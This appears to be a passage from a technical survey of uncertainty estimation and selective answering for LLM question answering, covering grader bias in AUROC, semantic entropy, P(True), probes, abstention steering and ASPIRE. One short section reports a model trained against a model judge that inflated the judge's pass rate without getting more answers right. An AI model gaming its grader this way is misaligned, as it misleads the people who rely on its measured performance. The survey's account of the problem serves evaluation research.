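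The third option is a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and assesses whether the answer is right. A competent judge should accept the wordy answer and reject "Vitamin C". A judge that replies "correct" or "incorrect" needs no cut-off, but its verdicts depend on the model, the prompt and sometimes chance.

People now test chat models, which often give wordy answers, against datasets whose reference answers are often one or two words long. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that most exact-match failures came from differences in how models phrased their answers. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), one of five systems ranked last on Natural Questions under word matching, with 50.7% of its answers marked correct, but third under human grading, with 70.3%. On TriviaQA,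 the two grading methods differed by at most 4.7 percentage points and ranked the five systems in the same order.

### When the grader and the selection score share a bias

Some grading errors are more harmful than others. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that are unrelated to the selection score from errors that are correlated with it.

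Let u be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and v the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares an answer graded right with one graded wrong. There are four possibilities for such a pair:

- Both grades are correct, with probability uv. The selection score orders the pair properly with probability equal to the true AUROC.
- Both answers are really right, or both are really wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the score, the order is a coin toss.
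- Both grades are incorrect, with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). The score then appears to succeed exactly when it fails.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − ½).

With u = v = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on a large test set the better score still has the higher measured AUROC, as long as u + v is above 1. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show that if grades are flipped at random with probability p, the measured value is AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. This agrees with the formula above when half the answers are right. If 80% are right, flipping 10% of the grades moves the measured AUROC further towards 0.5, because right answers then make up almost a third of the small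 group graded wrong.

The coin-toss step fails if grading errors depend on something that also affects the selection score. Answer length is the obvious candidate, since the probability of a whole answer and its Rouge-L F1 both tend to fall as the answer gets longer. A long correct answer can therefore get a low selection score and a failing grade, and the evaluation then wrongly counts the low score as detecting an error.

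In an extreme case, a test set has equal numbers of short right, short wrong, long right and long wrong answers, and the grader marks every long answer wrong. A selection score that only ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. But only the short right answers are graded right, and the score ties them with the short wrong answers and ranks them above both long groups, so its measured AUROC is (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83. A better score that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 measures only 0.70, because a third of the answers graded wrong are actually right. The evaluator would therefore choose the worse score, and a larger test set would only increase confidence in that choice.

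Santilli and colleagues' argument applies to anything that affects both a model's confidence and the grading of its answers. Rare words, for example, could both lower the model's confidence and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

### How large the distortion is in practice

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven grading functions, using four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions without the supporting pages. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, which made answers longer than most reference answers. Changing the grading function changed the ranking of the methods as well as their AUROC values. Scores based only on answer length were competitive when graders measured word overlap or similarity between numerical representations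 of the texts, but came last when language models judged the answers.

They also collected four human grades for each of 450 answers. The two graders that agreed best with people were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to act as a judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent. Their grades varied little with answer length, probably because these models compare the answer's claims with the reference, so restating the question adds nothing to the comparison. In Rouge-L F1, by contrast, every extra word lowers precision. Rouge-L recall, which also ignores the answer's length, came next in agreement with people. Their earlier paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, had traced the conflicting conclusions of two previous evaluations to this same interaction.

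*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much AUROC can depend on the grader. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability per token, had an AUROC of 0.852 when Rouge-L with a cut-off of 0.3 graded the answers, and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is relative to the lower figure; relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, moving it from fourth to first among six methods.

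Grading with Rouge-L sometimes gives a score a lower AUROC than grading with the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.733 under Rouge-L and 0.789 under the judge. Length can also be a real sign of error. With a few example answers in the prompt, Llama's wrong answers tended to be longer, so the average length of several sampled answers gave a mean AUROC of 0.72 under the judge's grades, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77. However, repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information, which is strong evidence that length can distort the measurement.

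Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence scores under human and automatic grades, using 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. The scores with the highest AUROC under human grades generally lost the most under automatic grades. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grades and lost 0.11 on average even under the better automatic graders. The weakest score started at 0.69 and lost 0.07. The formula for unrelated errors predicts some of this difference, since an AUROC further above 0.5 loses more, but it can't explain changes in rank. On ambiguous questions, the score that ranked first for the same model under human grades had an average rank of 6.4 out of 7 under the worst automatic graders. Some of the rank changes could be due to chance, since there were only 100 answers for each combination of model and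 question set.

### A human audit of exact match

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making Qwen3-14B abstain, grading its answers by exact match, and then checked a sample of the grades. The sample contained 150 responses to 144 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from NQ-Open. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response, and one person, who could see the accepted answers, reviewed all the labels.

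| Exact-match evaluation | Responses | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | all 64 right |
| Wrong | 62 | 40 right, 19 wrong, 3 unclear |
| Abstention | 24 | all 24 abstentions |

Of the 40 correct answers that exact match had marked wrong, 21 came from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues stratified the sample by automatic grade and by how the competing systems had treated each answer, so its proportions, including the two-thirds of rejected answers that were correct, do not carry over to the full test sets. The sample is still informative about the direction of the errors, since every confirmed grading error was a correct answer marked wrong.

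The main TriviaQA finding was that a version of the model trained to select answers scored higher than a calibrated confidence filter under a rule that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. With the reviewed grades, this advantage fell only from 0.01830 to 0.01797 points per question, with a 99% interval of 0.0103 to 0.0256. On NQ-Open, the advantage fell from 0.0188 to about 0.015, and the 99% interval included zero.

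This is reassuring about TriviaQA but not conclusive, because all the unreviewed answers kept their exact-match grades. Shared bias could also affect the comparison, since the selector was trained on 8,000 answers graded by exact match. If it learned to assign low confidence to correct answers with unusual wording, exact match would also mark those answers wrong at test time, which would inflate the selector's measured performance. A fuller check would grade a random sample of the test answers by hand and compare the two systems on that sample alone.

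### Risks of model judges

Model judges reduce the length problem but make other errors. Terven and colleagues tried a local model as a judge in earlier work and dropped it after it gave the expected verdict on only 44 of 56 deliberately difficult cases. Even a good judge adds noise, because its verdict can change with the prompt or on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that using a single judge gives AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many differences between published methods. Computing AUROC separately under four varied judges and averaging the results roughly halves the standard deviation, but adding judges beyond about ten brings little further improvement.

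A judge can also share a bias with the score it is testing. If one model both judges the answers and supplies the selection score, it may mark plausible falsehoods as correct and also give them high confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues warn that this would inflate the score's AUROC, though they expect the effect to be limited where the judge makes few errors.

The risk is greater when developers train a system against a judge and then test it with the same one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems received its reward from a judge without reference answers. In one run, the share of solutions the judge passed rose from 65% to 81%, while the share with the correct final answer stayed near 24%. Three of five runs showed this kind of inflation. Using a different model as judge did not solve the problem. In the run above, the share of wrong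 solutions that a second judge accepted rose from 35% to 62%.

A judge that sees the reference answer is harder to fool in this way, so these figures should not be read as estimates for TriviaQA. But independent testing also matters outside mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models' scores from their training judge, Qwen3-4B, rose quickly, but their scores from a larger judge improved only a little. A model trained to abstain with a judge's verdicts as its reward needs to be tested by a different grader, preferably including people.

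### What an evaluation should report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the grading. They need the accepted answers and the rules for ignoring differences in form for exact match, the variant (F1 or recall) and the cut-off for Rouge-L, and the prompt and exact version for a model judge. Judge models can become unavailable. For example, the provider retired the judge behind the main results of *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models with written grading criteria, so the later experiments required a newer version and regraded baselines.

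An evaluation should also report how well the grader agrees with people on a sample of the same models' answers. Percentage agreement alone can mislead, because if 90% of answers are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for that grader, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends using a chance-corrected figure as the main measure. But kappa can be low even for a reasonable grader when nearly all answers fall in one class, as *CLEV* (2025) reports for TriviaQA. Reporting the counts of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers avoids relying on either measure.

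Two graders with similar error rates can produce different rankings of selection scores, so high agreement with human grades does not ensure that an automatic grader will identify the better score. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend comparing the scores' AUROCs using both human and automatic grades. In their experiments, even a small human-graded sample was enough to distinguish good graders from bad ones, though comparing two selection scores with similar AUROCs will require more answers.

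Finally, a paper should also report its main results with a second grader of a different kind, chosen before anyone sees the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that picking the most favourable grader raised the share of datasets on which perplexity placed among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44.4%. If the two graders disagree about which score is better, the paper should use the human-graded answers to decide, or treat the comparison as unresolved if there are too few of them.

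## Confidence scores from an unchanged model

A developer can get a selection score without altering the answering model. They can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, sample several answers and measure how well they agree, prompt the model to state a confidence level, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods differ widely in the resources they require, and each ranks some wrong answers too high for its own reasons.

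### Likelihood and predictive entropy

As a model writes an answer of T tokens, it assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T to the tokens it chooses. Their product shrinks with length, so the usual score is the average log-probability, or length-normalised likelihood:

s = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T.

Perplexity is e^(−s), where s is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so low perplexity means high confidence. Because s is an average, three tokens with probability 0.9 each get the same score as ten tokens with probability 0.9 each. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. However, the developer needs access to them, which many commercial services don't provide.

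Averaging token probabilities can hide the model's low confidence in the one word that determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers the vitamin question with a ten-token sentence ending in "vitamin C", giving 0.99 to each of the first nine tokens and only 0.30 to "C". The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.88, so a correct one-token answer to another question, with a probability of 0.80, would rank below it.

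Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over every string y that the model could write. Nobody can list all those strings, so one samples K answers, often ten, and averages −ln p(y) over them. The cost is K extra answers per question. High entropy means low confidence, so the selection score is −H.

Predictive entropy treats different wordings as different answers. In the earlier example, the three correct wordings of "vitamin K" had probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15. If the remaining 0.25 goes to "Vitamin C", the entropy is 1.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Merging the three correct wordings lowers it to 0.56 nats, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

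### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy merges different wordings of the same answer before computing the entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 and found that it predicted answer accuracy better than entropy over strings did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

One samples K answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second, smaller model usually makes that judgement. If group c contains n_c of the K answers, then in the simplest version

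SE = −Σ (n_c / K) ln(n_c / K).

Suppose ten sampled answers to the vitamin question fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Vitamin C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Vitamin E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 nats |

With ten samples, the value ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, when all ten mean different things.

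Now suppose that all ten answers are "Vitamin C". They form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0 nats. The wrong answer gets the best possible score, so it passes any threshold that accepts any answers. It also ranks above the first case, in which the most common answer was right. Semantic entropy detects errors when the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but drawing more samples won't help with an error that the model makes every time.

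Zero entropy is weak evidence even that the model is certain. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give that answer in all ten samples with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The score can also take at most 42 values, because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, and many questions may tie at zero.

The method takes a lot of computation. The model has to generate ten extra answers, and a full comparison checks 45 pairs in both directions, though comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer checks. But this version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose probabilities are hidden.

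Both kinds of entropy describe the question rather than a particular answer. If the system returned one of the two "Vitamin C" samples in the table, that answer would have the same entropy as "Vitamin K".

### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) rates the answer itself. The developer shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the word "True":

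P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, request to judge).

This takes one extra pass through the model to generate a single token. It avoids the problem of length because the judgement is one word, however long the answer was.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They then used P(True) to extend this to open-ended answers, with encouraging results that improved with model size. Results improved further when the model saw many of its own samples before evaluating one of them, though this required generating those samples.

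Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, also replaced the probability of a whole text with the probability of one token. They had PaLM-2 and GPT-3 either judge each answer separately or choose among several, sometimes with "None of the above" as an option. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. The resulting scores improved accuracy and tracked text quality better than likelihood-based scores did.

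The dependence on model size is a problem for small models. Without training in self-evaluation, Chen and colleagues' tuned OPT-2.7B distinguished its correct CoQA answers from its incorrect ones little better than chance. P(True) also draws on the same knowledge as the answer, so a model that has learned the false claim that vitamin C helps blood to clot may well rate it as true.

When token probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number from 0 to 100. This adds a few tokens to the answer or takes one short extra request. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and then rated their confidence in their answers. The probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared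 with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence in ten worded classes and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical confidence. Stated numbers can also bunch together. On MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so the scores could not rank those answers against each other.

Stated confidence sometimes does better than this. Ilia and Aziz reported an AUROC of 0.92 on TriviaQA. A difference in tasks may explain part of the gap, since Kumaran's models chose among supplied options that included plausible wrong ones. A developer has to test the confidence score on the model and questions they intend to use.

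*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* finds that even leading models are prone to severe overconfidence, but that prompting them for several candidate answers, with a confidence for each, makes the stated values more reliable. Recalibrating the values afterwards also helps, though it can't improve the ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order.

### Probes on the model's hidden states

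A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the network at one layer and one token position. If h is that list of numbers, a logistic-regression probe estimates

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on questions whose answers someone has graded. The model itself stays the same. At run time the extra cost is one weighted sum, which is negligible, but the developer needs access to the hidden states as well as several hundred graded answers.

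If the probe reads the state just before the answer begins, the system can abstain without writing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict a similar quantity, "P(IK)", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The predictions were good and partly generalized to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated there. Trained scores typically have this weakness. A probe trained on trivia questions may be poor at predicting which medical questions the model can answer.

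A probe can also be trained to predict semantic entropy. Each training question is labeled by whether its semantic entropy is above or below the median, and the probe is trained to predict that label. This requires no graded answers, and no sampling at run time. However, the probe also misses the errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compared likelihood, semantic entropy, a semantic-entropy probe and a correctness probe on four current small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. It used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). A model judge graded the answers. For each model and dataset, 70% of the questions went to training, 15% to setting thresholds and 15%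 to testing.

Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC of any single score on all three datasets, with 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on MedicalQA. The earlier finding that it works well on knowledge questions has therefore held up. Likelihood has held up less well, averaging 0.65 on TriviaQA and only 0.50, or chance, for Gemma. Some of its stronger results in older papers, such as those for Mistral on NQ-Open, came from grading answers by word overlap.

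The averages don't show the large differences between models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better than the correctness probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81), but the probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including both right answers and confident errors. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the errors as riskier.

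This suggests using both the entropy and the probe's output. A second logistic regression takes them as inputs and produces a combined score. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the combined score raised AUROC to 0.91 and cut excess AURC, the gap between the AURC of the actual ranking and that of a perfect one, from 0.094 to 0.046.

To test whether a system can keep its error rate within a chosen limit, the experimenters also set target risks from 5% to 30%. For each target, they chose the threshold that allowed the most answers on the threshold-setting questions while keeping the risk within the target. They then measured how far the risk on the test questions was above or below the target. The table gives averages over the four models, with the distance from the target in percentage points, and lower is better throughout.

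| Score | TriviaQA: excess AURC | Distance from target | BioASQ: excess AURC | Distance from target | MedicalQA: excess AURC | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.217 | 18.9 | 0.245 | 27.8 | 0.260 | 55.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.094 | 8.4 | 0.164 | 10.9 | 0.206 | 41.1 |
| Correctness probe | 0.103 | 6.1 | 0.186 | 21.5 | 0.236 | 49.1 |
| Likelihood + probe | 0.099 | 6.2 | 0.177 | 15.8 | 0.236 | 52.8 |
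| Semantic entropy + probe | 0.078 | 5.3 | 0.162 | 15.6 | 0.224 | 49.4 |

Combining likelihood with the probe works better than likelihood alone on every dataset. On TriviaQA, though, the combination is hardly better than the probe alone, so its performance there comes mostly from the probe.

Adding the probe to semantic entropy gives mixed results, so the paper's conclusion that the combination consistently helps is too strong here. On TriviaQA, adding the probe lowers both average excess AURC and the distance from target. On BioASQ, excess AURC barely changes and the distance from target grows, mainly because Qwen's rises from 19.7 to 38.9 points. On MedicalQA, both get worse. Of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, the combination beats semantic entropy alone in seven by excess AURC, but in only five by AUROC or by distance from target. Llama does worse with the combination on all three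 datasets by all three measures.

The way the combination was trained may explain some of these losses. The second regression was fitted to the probe's outputs on the probe's own training questions, where the probe is more accurate than on new ones. This would tend to give the probe too much weight. For Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and the probe 0.57, but the combination reached only 0.63. Fitting the second regression on new questions would be a sensible correction.

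The figures are also noisy. Each test set had 150 questions, and the standard deviation of AUROC under resampling was between about 2 and 6 points. The distances on MedicalQA need particular care to interpret, because the models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly. When a system found no acceptable threshold and answered nothing, the measure used the model's overall error rate instead. Refusing every question may be the right decision at a 10% target, but this measure counts it as a very large miss.

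Despite these reservations, a good AUROC for semantic entropy doesn't guarantee that a low error rate is attainable. For Ministral on BioASQ, neither likelihood nor the entropy-based scores could bring selective risk below 15% at any useful coverage, because too many of the most confident answers were wrong. Scores that included the correctness probe could bring it below that level. All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may fail in other ways.

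### Whether models act on their confidence

A prompt can also let the model decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether that decision depends on the model's confidence. They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a dataset of hard factual questions, into four-option multiple-choice questions.

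In phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options. The experimenters recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match observed accuracy on another 1,000 questions. They also asked separately for a confidence rating in words. In phase 2, a fifth option let the models abstain. In phase 3, the experimenters altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. In phase 4, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100.

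Phase 1 confidence predicted which questions each model would abstain on in phase 2. For GPT-4o, it was a far better predictor than question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or the question's topic and wording. But confidence alone accounted for only a modest part of the variation in abstention (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit).

One can calculate an implicit threshold from these data, which is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. If the log-odds of abstaining are β₀ + β_C × confidence, the threshold is −β₀/β_C. In practice, it is adjusted for question difficulty.

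| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstention rate in phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Instructed threshold at which the model abstains half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |

GPT-4o's implicit threshold is less certain than the table suggests, because the published regression with confidence as its only predictor gives 56% (2.746/4.871) rather than 77%. The transition between abstaining and answering is gradual in every model, so none applies a sharp cutoff.

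In the last column, which comes from phase 4, a model with calibrated confidence that followed the instruction perfectly would have a value of 80%. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time, even when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. The original instruction hardly changed Gemma's behavior, so the experimenters had to choose a working version from 20 paraphrases. Writing "abstain if you are less than 80% sure" in a prompt is therefore no substitute for applying a threshold to a measured score.

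Phase 3 provided the causal evidence. The experimenters averaged Gemma's internal activity over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which that preference was weak. Adding the resulting vector during new questions lowered abstention to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to as much as 66.5%, compared with about 28% without intervention.

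This vector might encode a readiness to answer rather than confidence, because the experimenters selected the questions by the margin between answering and abstaining. The statistical analysis doesn't settle this. A shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers accounts for 67% of the effect, but Gemma always picked the most probable option, so such a shift reduces abstentions almost by definition. Kumaran's follow-up addresses the objection better. Its vector came from Gemma 4's internal state before the model was given any option to abstain, and was specific to stated confidence. Adding it still changed how often the model later abstained.

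That follow-up also helps explain why stated confidence is a weak selection score. After answering and rating its confidence, each model decided whether to commit to the answer or say "I don't know". Confidence stated in worded classes predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For the probability of the chosen option, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, showed the same pattern.

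Anyone building a reliable system needs to know how well these abstentions remove errors. In phase 2, GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7%. DeepSeek declined 82%, which raised its accuracy from 67.7% to 76.7%. Steering Gemma from 93% coverage down to 33.5% raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%.

A threshold on the option probability should do better than the model's own abstentions. For GPT-4o, the option probability had an AUROC of 0.746 on the test questions. If the probabilities for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with the same coverage as GPT-4o's own abstentions would give a selective accuracy of about 82%, which is 13 points higher than the abstentions gave. This is a rough estimate, and the paper doesn't report the comparison, but the gap is large.

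The phase 2 prompt may have made the models' choices look worse than they are. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so a model could abstain because the options might all be wrong. The experimenters also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore apply to models that abstain when allowed to, and other models may rarely do so.

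### Choosing a score

The choice of confidence score depends mostly on how much of the model the developer can see, how many extra answers the budget allows, and whether graded answers are available.

| Available | Score to try first | Extra cost per question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only, small budget | Stated confidence, with several candidate answers | A short reply | Overconfidence and many ties |
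| Text output only, larger budget | Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus grouping | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Token probabilities, small budget | P(True), with likelihood as a baseline | One short pass | Small models judge poorly; the model confirms its own misconceptions |
| Hidden states, no graded training answers | Semantic-entropy probe | Almost none | The blind spots of semantic entropy |
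| Hidden states and several hundred graded answers | Correctness probe | Almost none | New kinds of question |
| All of these | Semantic entropy plus correctness probe | About ten answers, plus grouping | A weak probe can spoil a good entropy score |

Predictive entropy is not in the table because it needs token probabilities in addition to the samples used for semantic entropy, and it rises when the same answer is worded differently across samples. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option is the natural starting point, since the answer is a single token with only one wording.

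Graded answers are worth collecting even for scores that need no training. Without them, the developer can't tell whether stated confidence on the intended questions behaves as it did for Ilia and Aziz or as it did for Kumaran, and can't find the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate. With a few hundred graded answers, the developer can compare semantic entropy with scores that don't need repeated sampling, and use sampling only if it yields noticeably more coverage at the required accuracy. The developer can also count the errors that have zero entropy. If there are many, the budget is better spent on grading answers to train a probe than on drawing more samples.

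## ASPIRE: tuning soft prompts to answer and to judge the answer

Small language models are often bad at judging their own answers when simply asked to, so Chen and colleagues trained them to do it. Their method, ASPIRE, trains an existing model first to answer one kind of question, and then to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training updates only a small set of added parameters, not the model's original weights.

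### Training the two prompts

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, so a written instruction reaches the network as a short sequence of vectors. In 2021, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant proposed training such vectors directly instead of writing the instruction in words. Training adjusts the vectors until the model does the task well, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The resulting soft prompt need not correspond to any words.

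ASPIRE has two soft prompts of 50 vectors each, an answering prompt A and a judging prompt J. In OPT-2.7B, each vector has 2,560 numbers, so each prompt has 50 × 2,560 = 128,000 trained parameters. The two prompts total 256,000 parameters, about 0.01% of the model's size.

Training starts with the answering prompt. The developer puts A in front of a training question x and adjusts it so that the reference answer y becomes more probable. If y has T tokens, the loss is

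loss(A) = −(1/T) × [ln p(y₁ | A, x) + ln p(y₂ | A, x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | A, x, y₁ … y_{T−1})].

This is the ordinary training loss of a language model, except that training updates only A. If the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the loss is 0.46. It falls to 0 as both probabilities approach 1.

Next, the tuned model generates ten answers to each training question by beam search, which builds answers in parallel and keeps only the ten most probable partial answers after each token. The ten answers differ from each other, but all have a fairly high probability. ASPIRE labels an answer "correct" if its Rouge-L against the reference is above 0.9 and "wrong" otherwise.

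Chen and colleagues chose this strict cut-off after grading by hand ten answers to each of 50 training questions per dataset. At 0.9, no wrong answer passed, but the cut-off does reject some right answers. For the vitamin question, it rejects "K" because the Rouge-L against "Vitamin K" is only 0.67.

The last step trains the judging prompt. The input is now the answering prompt, the question, one candidate answer ŷ and the judging prompt, in that order, and the model has to predict the word "correct" or "wrong". For each question, let C be the set of correct answers (the reference and up to two correct candidates) and W the set of wrong ones (up to ten candidates). The loss is

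loss(J) = average over C of −ln p("correct" | A, x, ŷ, J) + average over W of −ln p("wrong" | A, x, ŷ, J).

If beam search found no wrong answer, a default such as the empty string takes its place, so every question contributes to both averages.

The two averages have equal weight, no matter how often the model is right. On a dataset where most answers are wrong, such as TriviaQA, equal weighting tends to push the judge's probabilities above the true frequencies of correct answers, so the probabilities may rank answers well without being calibrated.

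### Scoring a new answer

To answer a new question, the system uses the answering prompt alone. It then appends the judging prompt and computes

P(correct) = p("correct") / (p("correct") + p("wrong")).

The selection score combines this with the length-normalised likelihood, here the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities:

g = (1 − α) × ln(likelihood) + α × ln P(correct), with α = 0.25.

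Suppose one answer has a likelihood of 0.6 and a P(correct) of 0.9. Its score is 0.75 × ln 0.6 + 0.25 × ln 0.9 = −0.41. A second answer, with a likelihood of 0.7 and a P(correct) of 0.3, scores 0.75 × ln 0.7 + 0.25 × ln 0.3 = −0.57. ASPIRE therefore ranks the first answer higher, even though its likelihood is lower.

Because likelihood has three times the weight of self-evaluation, the answer with a likelihood of 0.6 outscores the one with 0.7 if its P(correct) is more than (0.7/0.6)³ ≈ 1.59 times as high. In the example, it is three times as high. The logarithm also means that self-evaluation mainly rules out answers with a low P(correct). Raising P(correct) from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.02 to the score, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.05 subtracts 0.72. An answer with a likelihood of 0.9 and a P(correct) of 0.05 scores −0.83, below the −0.71 of an answer with a likelihood of 0.4 and a P(correct)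 of 0.9.

Training the judging prompt cannot change the answers. The model processes text from left to right, so the prompt's vectors, which come after the answer, cannot affect it, and the model's weights and the answering prompt are already frozen. ASPIRE and the competing scores therefore rank the same answers, so any difference in AUACC comes from the ranking.

The order of the input also saves computation. The system has already processed the question and answer while writing, and it can reuse the stored internal states, so judging takes one more pass through the model. Semantic entropy's ten extra answers take about 50 passes if each is five tokens long. Chen and colleagues' version of P(True) also needs more computation than ASPIRE, because the model has to process four sampled answers before judging the proposed one.

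### Results on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD

Chen and colleagues trained separate prompts for each dataset on 50,000 of its questions and tested them on 5,928 to 8,000 others. The table compares ASPIRE with semantic entropy on the same tuned models, with all figures in percentages. GPT2-XL is an older open model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

| Tuned model and dataset | Accuracy | AUACC, semantic entropy | AUACC, ASPIRE | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, ASPIRE |
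|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, CoQA | 80.45 | 91.23 | 92.63 | 74.61 | 80.25 |
| OPT-2.7B, TriviaQA | 29.21 | 53.58 | 55.06 | 81.55 | 84.44 |
| OPT-2.7B, SQuAD | 83.27 | 93.21 | 94.73 | 76.53 | 82.60 |
| GPT2-XL, CoQA | 69.18 | 84.40 | 85.65 | 75.16 | 78.32 |
| GPT2-XL, TriviaQA | 17.45 | 36.68 | 38.06 | 81.40 | 83.23 |
| GPT2-XL, SQuAD | 75.44 | 88.62 | 89.86 | 75.26 | 78.35 |

ASPIRE has the higher value in every row. On TriviaQA, though, predictive entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy. ASPIRE's AUROC lead over predictive entropy shrinks to 2.3 points for OPT-2.7B and 1.0 for GPT2-XL.

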